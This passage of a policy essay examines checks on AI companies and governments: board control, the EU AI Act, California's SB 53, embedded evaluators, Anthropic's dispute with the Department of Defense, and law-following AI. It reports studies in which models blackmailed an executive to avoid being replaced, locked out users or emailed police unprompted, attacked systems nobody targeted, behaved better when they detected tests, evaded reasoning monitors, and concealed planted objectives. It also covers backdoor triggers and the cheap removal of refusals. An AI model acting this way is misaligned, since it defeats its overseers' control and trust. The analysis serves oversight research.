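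Sceptics reply that everyone around the trustees would lose money if the chief executive were dismissed. An employee with $4 million of shares would lose $1 million if the dismissal cut the share price by a quarter, while the benefit of a safer company would be spread over the whole world. Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. It could struggle to meet these commitments if a long quarrel frightened customers and lenders. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic listed, Amodei promised it would not "bend to either business or political pressure". But a promise from the chief executive cannot protect directors who want to remove him. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust,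 was asked after the OpenAI crisis whether we could see the same at Anthropic. "Yes, I think we could," she told TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

The sceptics have the stronger argument for now, though they rely heavily on one case. Investors can also force out a head whom the formal rules protect. In 2017 Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, resigned as chief executive after several of its largest investors demanded it, although he and his allies controlled most of the votes. At both companies, the side with the formal majority lost because it needed the people who opposed it. Extra votes therefore give a head less protection than they appear to in a company that needs outside money.

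If ordinary shareholders could dismiss the head of any AI company at will, there would be a different risk that a cautious chief executive might lose the job for being cautious. In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII 2026), which represents large pension funds, argues for one vote per share because a single class of voting stock keeps a board accountable to all shareholders. That is a good argument if the worry is that a founder will waste investors' money, but shareholders would bear the whole cost of delaying a profitable model and only a small part of the harm if it helped someone seize power.

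Fortune (2026) notes the usual defence of extra votes, that they let founders focus on a longer-term vision. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing. This suggests that founder control has not been bad for investors on average. Those returns don't show whether founder control is safe for everyone else, since the same votes would protect both a founder who slowed down for safety and one who built a secret loyalty into the company's models.

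The staff may also have less influence in future. OpenAI's employees won in 2023 because the company could not operate without them. If AI agents did most of the research and took instructions from the directors, the directors could dismiss a popular head and keep the company running. If the agents took instructions from the head, he could ignore both the directors and the staff until a court order was enforced against him. Before voting to dismiss him, the directors would therefore need to make sure that somebody else could lock him out of the computers and the model weights.

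## Outside checks on companies and on governments that control AI

A founder who can outvote all other shareholders combined still has to obey a judge. But the state can act against the founder only if officials learn what is happening inside the company, have a legal power that covers the case, and are willing to use it. A government that controls AI may have no superior to hold it to account.

### What the law lets outsiders demand

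The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

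These powers mainly cover models that a company offers to European customers. They may not cover a model that the company uses only in its offices in California, and the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, yet these are the two kinds of AI that would most interest somebody planning a coup.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of what companies do internally but gives the state no power to stop a model. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which a company with revenue of $10 billion a year earns in under an hour. thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic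 wrote one safety framework for this law and kept a different one "for real". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Outsiders often need an employee to tell them what to ask for. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected illegality. Since August 2026, the EU has protected workers of every kind who report breaches of the AI Act, and an employer that punishes a worker who reported a breach must prove that it had another reason.

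These laws cover some dangers much better than others. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one of three causes: an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If an engineer discovers that a model secretly obeys the chief executive of the company that developed it, and that the chief executive had this loyalty built in, the danger may fit none of these causes.

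### What the companies promised in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for the AI industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents under test at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so they could check how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished models. Limiting the pace of progress would require agreement among companies, and eventually among governments.

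Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but promised nothing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the leaders' position as saying that the pace is too fast and none of them can slow down alone. Each company can in fact slow its own work, but not its rivals', so one that paused might lose its place at the frontier without making anybody safer. This is a coordination problem, though it also gives each company a convenient reason not to slow down.

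Later that month President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

Anthropic has kept much of its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto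 METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public.

This is better than Anthropic's earlier position. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. But the companies still choose who evaluates them, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. thezvi concludes that neither company has delivered all that "employee-like access" implied, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Six people would also struggle to follow the work of a company whose AI agents do much of the research.

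### Who can stop a system?

Rosenbacke and his co-authors, three of whom work on tools for reviewing decisions, propose testing such arrangements by asking every AI company who inside it can stop a system, who outside it can, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A satisfactory answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. They would also accept an honest admission that the company has not yet stopped anything, which they prefer to a description of a process because nobody can know whether an untested power works.

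METR fails the part of the test about outsiders because it can look, warn and publish, but cannot stop anything. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have protection and powers that the evaluators lack. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, which may freeze a product or block a dividend.

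| Outsider | What it can demand | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents and access for testing | The supply of a model in Europe |
| California, under SB 53 | Published policies, incident reports, risk summaries | Nothing |
| METR, at Anthropic | Most internal information about risk | Nothing |
| A court | Evidence relevant to a case | Whatever the judge has legal grounds to forbid |

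An order from the US government has already led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models within hours. An outsider with state backing can therefore halt a frontier model quickly.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving supervisors the power to stop an AI company from taking a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A common fund would pay the supervisors, and the company could not dismiss them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest starting with a contract, since American banks supervised one another by agreement before the law required it. They concede that a company could withdraw from the contract when a stop became expensive, so the arrangement would eventually need a statute.

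A regulator may also leave its legal powers unused. Switzerland's bank regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor can also learn of a problem too late. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company understood its significance only after an audit in July. A supervisor with full legal power to stop those agents would have had no reason to use it for about two months.

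### Two lawsuits and a bill

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's law against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported. Their evidence includes warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. A judge who agreed could issue an order that the state would enforce, but would first have to accept that a law about business practices covers a decision this large.

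In September, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for nearly the opposite reason. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The subscribers will need to prove an agreement, since companies may lawfully reach the same opinion separately. Even a weak case could discourage companies from restraining one another. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Congress could avoid the problem by imposing a limit on all of the companies, because they would not have to agree on one among themselves.

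In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability, as well as systems that show warning signs listed in the bill, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, and the magazine Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

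Amodei opposes a pause but wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he also wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, as the aviation authority can ground aircraft. Such an agency would give the heads of AI companies a superior who could act in time. But if it answered to the president, he could use it to shut down companies that displeased him and spare those that helped him.

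### Two keys and one president

American nuclear weapons have elaborate safeguards against misuse by anyone except the president. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers must each confirm that a launch order is genuine, then turn switches that one person could not reach alone. Normally a second crew in another centre has to do the same. But no one has to agree with the president's decision to launch, and the defence secretary cannot veto it. The officers who receive his order use a code to verify his identity, but they do not judge whether the decision is right.

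In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. Commanders say they would refuse an illegal order, and General John Hyten, then in charge of the nuclear forces, said so in 2017. Such refusals are a real check, but a president can look for a more willing general, as Nixon looked for a more willing official in 1973 when his attorney general refused to fire the Watergate special prosecutor.

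The usual defence of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, but this does not justify it when the president wants to strike first and has days to think. For those cases, the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the defence secretary should have to certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. The president can dismiss both, but he would have to find replacements before launching, and other people would notice.

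An AI company can easily copy the lower half of this system by requiring two employees to approve any access to the model weights. That protects the weights from a thief on the staff, but not from a chief executive or president who can order both employees to approve. The argument from speed is also weaker here, since retraining a model or giving it command of an army's robots rarely has to happen within half an hour. Requiring approval from a second person whom the leader doesn't control would therefore cause little harmful delay in most cases.

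### Anthropic against the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep limits on how the US government could use its AI model, Claude. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

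According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department responded on 24 February, when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

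Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department relied on two statutes.

In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a hearing and misused one of the statutes. She noted that the Department of War had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, even though it treated the company as a saboteur. The lawsuit had already made the government back away from its broadest claims. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the government's lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department.

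A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one in September to uphold the designation under the other statute. As ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that only its conduct mattered. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Department could reasonably fear that the model would fail to do something the Department needed. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissenting view that the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

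The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

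The Department and Anthropic could each obstruct the other but could not force it to cooperate. The Department could not make Anthropic sign, and it never carried out its threat to compel the company. The judges could declare a punishment illegal but could not make the Department buy Claude. Anthropic could withhold its consent, but Judge Lin found that it could not technically enforce its terms on the military or see how the military used the model. Anthropic might therefore never have found out if the Department had broken the contract.

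Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He had a point, since nobody elected Amodei, and a company that could dictate military policy would need someone to hold it to account. But Anthropic was declining to sell something, and it repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The officers at the Curragh, by contrast, had left their government with no other army to use. Hegseth also said the other suppliers had not raised Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic's refusal could therefore protect Americans from surveillance by Claude but not by other AI, and only Congress could have set the same limit for every supplier.

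### One project or several

Anthropic's refusal would have mattered more if the company had been the only supplier, but the government would then have had a much stronger reason to take it over. People who want to make advanced AI safer disagree about whether a single project under a national government or an international body should build it, or several rivals should.

A single project would have no domestic rival to race against, whereas several projects may each move faster than any of them thinks wise. A single project would also keep the model weights in fewer places, making them easier to guard, and a legislature could focus all its inspectors on it. But a national project would still race against other countries, and Amodei himself says democracies should slow down only as far as they can while staying ahead of China.

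The argument for having rival AI projects is that whoever captures one will face others with comparable AI. Researchers at the rivals can examine the captured project's models for hidden loyalties, and its employees can leave for a competitor. Rivals may also help one another against the state. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

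Invented numbers help to show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that each project has a probability p of falling into the hands of somebody who wants to seize power, and that a single project's captor would succeed. With n projects, the chance that somebody captures at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5 percent, five projects raise this chance from 5 percent to about 23 percent. But the captor succeeds only if the other projects fail to stop him, so five projects are safer than one if the others would stop him at least 78 percent of the time. If closer supervision halves the risk to a single project, they would have to stop him 89 percent of the time.

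Whether rivals could expose or resist a captor therefore depends largely on how far ahead the leading project is. Those a few weeks behind might well manage it, but not those with far weaker AI. The calculation also assumes that nobody captures several projects at once. A president who can threaten all five companies with the same law may need only one campaign to control them, and the dispute with Anthropic suggests that some would give in sooner than others. The calculation leaves out accidents that racing might cause as well.

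Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who both worked on Forethought's study of coups, tentatively concluded in 2024 that a single Western project would be worse than several, largely because it would concentrate power. That seems right as long as the leading companies are closely matched and the same outside supervisor can inspect them all. If one company pulled far ahead, the public would face the dangers of a single project without the supervision.

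An international project might reduce the danger of capture by dividing control among governments. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused, in part because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working.

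Engineers could encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among five governments so that at least three had to cooperate to decrypt them. Any three could still conspire against the other two, like Hurwicz's guards. The split key also protects only the stored copy, because whoever controls the data centre has access to a working copy once the model is running.

### Giving legislatures and courts the same AI

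Forethought recommends sharing advanced AI among several independent institutions. A legislature could use it to search a budget for hidden spending. A court could use it to check a government's technical claim that its robots cannot be recalled.

Access to AI is a weak safeguard against the executive if the executive supplies it. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the US government, announced a deal to provide Claude to all three branches, including Congress and the courts. The agency is part of the executive branch, and six months later the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. A legislature that wants to use AI to check a president needs its own contract, money and engineers. It would also need a legal right to the newest models as soon as the executive has them, since a model from the previous year may miss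 what the newest one has hidden.

Wider access also increases the number of people who could leak or misuse a dangerous model. Congress already manages a similar risk with secret intelligence by limiting the most sensitive briefings to a few leaders of both parties. The same leaders could have supervised access to the strongest AI, without copies of the weights, and see records of what the executive has asked it to do. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures attach such conditions to military AI funding, and that governments be allowed to classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence.

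Opposition parties need to hold the right themselves. If the majority's leaders controlled the account, a president whose party held Congress could ask them not to look. Germany's rule that a quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry is a useful model, because the governing party cannot vote the inquiry down.

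## AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, and ways to verify them

A legislature with good AI advisers might recognise an illegal order within minutes, but the AI systems that received the order would still have to refuse it. If AI takes over officials' work, its developers could try to make it refuse the same orders that officials have refused.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, should obey their users only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which avoids breaking the law only when getting caught would hurt its boss. A henchman can look law-abiding for years, like a drug smuggler who never speeds. Hart drew a similar distinction between a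 thief who fears the police and a judge who treats the law as a standard for her own work.

In one scenario, set in 2032, a president secretly tells a team of military AI hacking agents to assassinate her election opponent. Human officers would know that this was murder and that they might go to prison for it. An AI agent has no career or freedom to lose, so it would have only the president's interests to consider unless its developers had built in some reluctance.

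Another of their examples is a prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine to punish him, permanently damaging his eyesight. At present the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and deceives the medical staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the staff did not know, and in some states the government is immune.

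O'Keefe and his co-authors want AI to give priority to the constitution, the central parts of criminal law and basic rules about harming others, but not to obey every law. They would tolerate some jaywalking, for example. They prefer law to a company's own ethical principles because elected legislators make the law, whereas the staff of AI companies are a tiny and unrepresentative group.

That argument is much weaker outside democracies. A law-following system in Brunei would serve the sultan, since he can amend the constitution alone. Even in a democracy, such a system would have no legal reason to refuse a president who finds a loophole, because the president has not broken the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at enormous speed or scale, which the law may not yet forbid.

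### When the law is unclear

A system that refuses illegal orders has to decide which orders are illegal. If it relied entirely on its own reading of the law, it might reach conclusions that no lawyer shares. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the system to predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to leave out some things that affect verdicts, such as the chance of bribing a juror, hiding the evidence or obtaining a pardon.

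Courts never rule on many of the legal questions that matter most for presidents. No court decided whether the bombing of Libya in 2011 amounted to "hostilities", so an AI system asked to continue the bombing after sixty days would have had little basis for predicting how a court would rule.

An American president can also settle what the law means for the executive branch, usually through lawyers at the Justice Department. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether a law-following system may disregard those lawyers' opinion. A system that always deferred would have helped to waterboard prisoners in 2002, because a memorandum said it was lawful, but one that never deferred would put its own opinion above an elected government's. A sensible compromise might be to defer on ordinary questions but require a court's approval for a short list of grave acts, such as using force against a legislature.

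Courts would then become a more attractive target. If one judge could change how every government AI system reads the law, somebody would try to influence that judge, and an honest mistake would spread to all of those systems at once. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

### Refusing without acting further

An AI system that discovers a crime could do more than refuse to help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described tests in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When its instructions also encouraged it to act boldly, it sometimes locked the users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police.

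Some of those emails might have done good in a real case, but there are strong reasons not to want this behaviour yet. A model often has only part of the relevant information, and a malicious user can forge evidence. A wrongful accusation can ruin someone, which is harder to put right than the delay a wrongful refusal usually causes. A system that acts against its users whenever it judges them to be criminals also has a power over them that nobody gave it. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and give whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now.

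Davidson points out that a plotter with a tenth of an automated army could win a coup if the other nine-tenths stood aside. Machines that merely refuse illegal orders might therefore not be enough to stop one. But if the law lets a parliament or court order the army to defend it, law-following robots would obey that order. Legislators would need to decide in advance who can give such an order when the commander in chief is leading the coup, and the robots would need a secure way to receive it.

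### What developers tell their models

Anthropic comes closest to asking an AI model to act like an official who refuses illegitimate orders. In *Claude's Constitution*, the model specification for Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) share the worry that replacing people with AI would remove a check on power grabs. They therefore want Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", in a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Claude must never help with the most extreme and flagrant attempts to seize control of a society.

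The test is legitimacy, which is broader than legality. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Under this test, Claude could refuse to help a president who dismantles democracy through loopholes, but the test also leaves more to the model's judgement.

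OpenAI's 2025 specification forbids models to help with persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. These bans would cover much of what a coup plotter needs, though the specification does not mention coups. It also forbids models to break the law. OpenAI's own rules rank above instructions from business customers and users, and the specification has no equivalent of Anthropic's clause about refusing requests from the developer.

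Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft in September 2026, puts more weight on human control. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code ranks above customers' and users' instructions, and Microsoft plans to use it in developing models from 2027.

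| Specification | Helping someone seize power | Orders from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Refuse | Refuse these too if they would concentrate power illegitimately |
| OpenAI, 2025 versions | Not named, though other bans cover parts of it | The developer's rules rank highest |
| Microsoft AI, draft of September 2026 | Absent from Help Net Security's list of prohibited help, which includes persecution and mass surveillance | The developer's code ranks highest |

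Anthropic's document covers only its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The clause about soldiers therefore gives little assurance about a model built for an army.

### Adding refusal to the officials' model

In the simplified model of officials who hold back effort when they fear a penalty, the officials become more obedient when machines are obedient and less obedient when machines refuse illegal orders.

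Suppose such systems do half the work. They work normally on lawful orders but contribute nothing to an illegal one, so average effort on an illegal order is

E = 0.5e,

where e is the effort of the human officials. An official's best choice is still e = 1 / (1 + 6.25(1 − E)²). Substituting for E gives

e × (1 + 6.25(1 − 0.5e)²) = 1.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is e of about 0.16, so E is about 0.08. Full obedience is no longer stable. Even if every official made full effort, average effort would be only 0.5 and the ruler would have a 25 percent chance of falling. Each official would then do better to cut his effort to 0.39, which would weaken the ruler further, and effort would keep dropping until it reached 0.16.

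| Who does the work | Officials' effort | Average effort | Illegal policy's value to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials only | 0.20 or 1 | 0.20 or 1 | 0.40 or 2 |
| Half officials, half machines that refuse | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Half officials, half machines that obey | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A lawful policy is worth 1 to the ruler in every row, so he keeps the law in the second row and breaks it in the third. In the first row, his choice depends on what the officials expect of one another.

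Far fewer refusing machines would be enough in this example. Near-full obedience disappears once they do more than about 4.4 percent of the work, because it depends on officials being almost certain that the ruler will survive. A small, dependable group of refusers takes that certainty away.

The example assumes that the ruler cannot give the machines' work to somebody else, and that officials know the machines will refuse. Officials who only suspect this may go on obeying. The machines would therefore do more good if public tests had confirmed that they refuse unlawful orders.

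### Do models refuse in practice?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 studies of cheating with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, a person asked either another person or an AI model to report die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. When told to cheat as much as possible, human helpers usually refused, although obeying would have earned them money, while the models usually complied. Telling a model specifically not to misreport the rolls helped more than a general reminder to be ethical, but it seldom stopped the cheating altogether.

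In a study of "agentic misalignment" published in June 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would use illegal means. Sixteen models from several developers each worked as an email agent in a fictional company. The agent learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Without being asked to, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and models from other companies did so at similar rates.

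Developers have released several generations of models since then, so these percentages do not describe the models of late 2026. Neither experiment involved a coup, and a model that will lie about dice when a few cents are at stake might still refuse to help overthrow a government. But officials often begin with smaller illegal acts, such as altering a record, and the models tended to follow orders of that kind.

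### Finding a planted loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty would pass most tests of refusal, because it would refuse everyone except the person it serves. Auditors have practised on models with planted secrets. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 invented flaws in the software that scored its answers. One flaw was that recipes scored higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. The model also learned to conceal this behaviour. Three teams that received the model's weights and training data discovered the objective. A fourth team, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

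This is more encouraging for inspectors with full access than for outsiders. Kun describes a survey of 435 tools for auditing AI. The survey distinguishes tools that query a system through access its developer provides from tools that have to collect evidence from outside. A parliament or newspaper investigating a secret loyalty would often have to use the second kind.

AI auditors could check many more models than human teams can. When Anthropic gave the same model to an AI auditor in July 2025, the auditor found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when it pooled the results of many investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to a country. None of the models revealed its hidden behaviour when asked directly. The AI auditor's success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted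 the behaviour, and stronger training against revealing it made it harder to detect.

A loyalty that stays dormant until the model receives a secret phrase would be even harder to find. If the phrase is twelve random letters, there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities, and an auditor testing a million a second would need some 3,000 years to try them all. Inspecting the weights or the training data might reveal the loyalty sooner, but planting a trigger may take little data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that 250 documents were enough to make models of various sizes produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. A loyalty that guides a model through a coup would be far more complicated, so the result shows only that a trigger can be hidden in a tiny part of the training data.

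### Checking which model is running

Even if auditors examine a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, a ministry could be running a different one. One way to check is with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights would change the hash. The auditors can publish the hash of the model they examined. A secure chip in the ministry's data centre can then compute the hash of the model it has loaded and sign the result with a key that the ministry cannot read or copy. Anybody can compare the two hashes, though they have to trust the chip's maker.

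A model with the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions, so verification has to cover the instructions too. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users who had asked about other subjects about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and evaded the usual review. It promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without approval.

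A published specification gives outsiders something to compare a model with. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany welcomes Claude's constitution as a contribution to transparency but thinks it could have gone further. A permanent record of every change to the model, with copies outside the company, would show who had departed from the specification. Requiring approval from two people helps only if the same boss cannot dismiss both.

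O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them any power. Their longer article with colleagues proposes, among other measures, chips that run only agents certified by an approved body. This restriction would be harder to evade than a fine, and it does not depend on catching anyone afterwards.

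### When a model recognises a test

Auditors can test a model's behaviour only in situations they create, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more signs that the model detected when testers were evaluating it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

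It can also be dangerous for a model to mistake reality for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

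A coup plotter could exploit this by telling the machines that the operation is an exercise. Many of the soldiers who took part in Turkey's failed coup in 2016 said their officers had told them the same thing. Some of them realised the truth when they met angry crowds, but a machine that discounts such evidence might carry on with the coup.

### Would refusing machines obstruct legitimate governments?

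Governments have reason to worry about machines that refuse orders. It took only about sixty officers at the Curragh to block an elected government's policy. If a whole army relied on one AI model, a single misreading of the law could halt all of it at once.

Most refusals could be wrong even if AI systems rarely make mistakes. Suppose a government gives its AI systems a million orders a day, ten of them seriously illegal. If the systems refuse 99 percent of the illegal orders and wrongly refuse one lawful order in a thousand, they will refuse about ten illegal orders and 1,000 lawful ones each day, so only about one refusal in a hundred will be correct.

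A partial answer is to let human officials carry out the refused orders themselves, under their own names. Most of the 1,000 lawful orders would then go ahead with some delay, while each illegal one would need a person willing to risk prosecution. The officials must do the work themselves. Nixon found a compliant official in one evening, and a ruler would need only one if a signature were enough to unlock the machines.

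Delay matters more in war. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that an autonomous weapon which wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target could endanger the allies who depend on it. It also records the concern that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Both are good reasons to have AI systems refuse only a short list of orders. For example, a rule that robots may not enter parliament without its permission would rarely hinder a legitimate government, and would cover the order that mattered most in Seoul. Governments could also buy systems from several developers, so that one model's mistake would not stop them all.

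### Who may amend the specification?

Further training can remove a model's refusals, sometimes cheaply. In 2023 Qi and colleagues disabled many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 downloadable models and found that refusal in each depended largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity. Suppressing that pattern stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests.

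Newer safeguards may be harder to remove, but developers need to be able to correct their models, and the same access lets them remove a refusal. Hobbes thought that a sovereign was not bound by laws he could repeal. A chief executive who can rewrite the specification and order the model's retraining is in much the same position. Under Claude's constitution, the model should stop helping if it has strong evidence of unauthorised training, but should not resist the training. This is probably wise, since a model that resisted would also resist the correction of its faults, but it means that people have to prevent such training.

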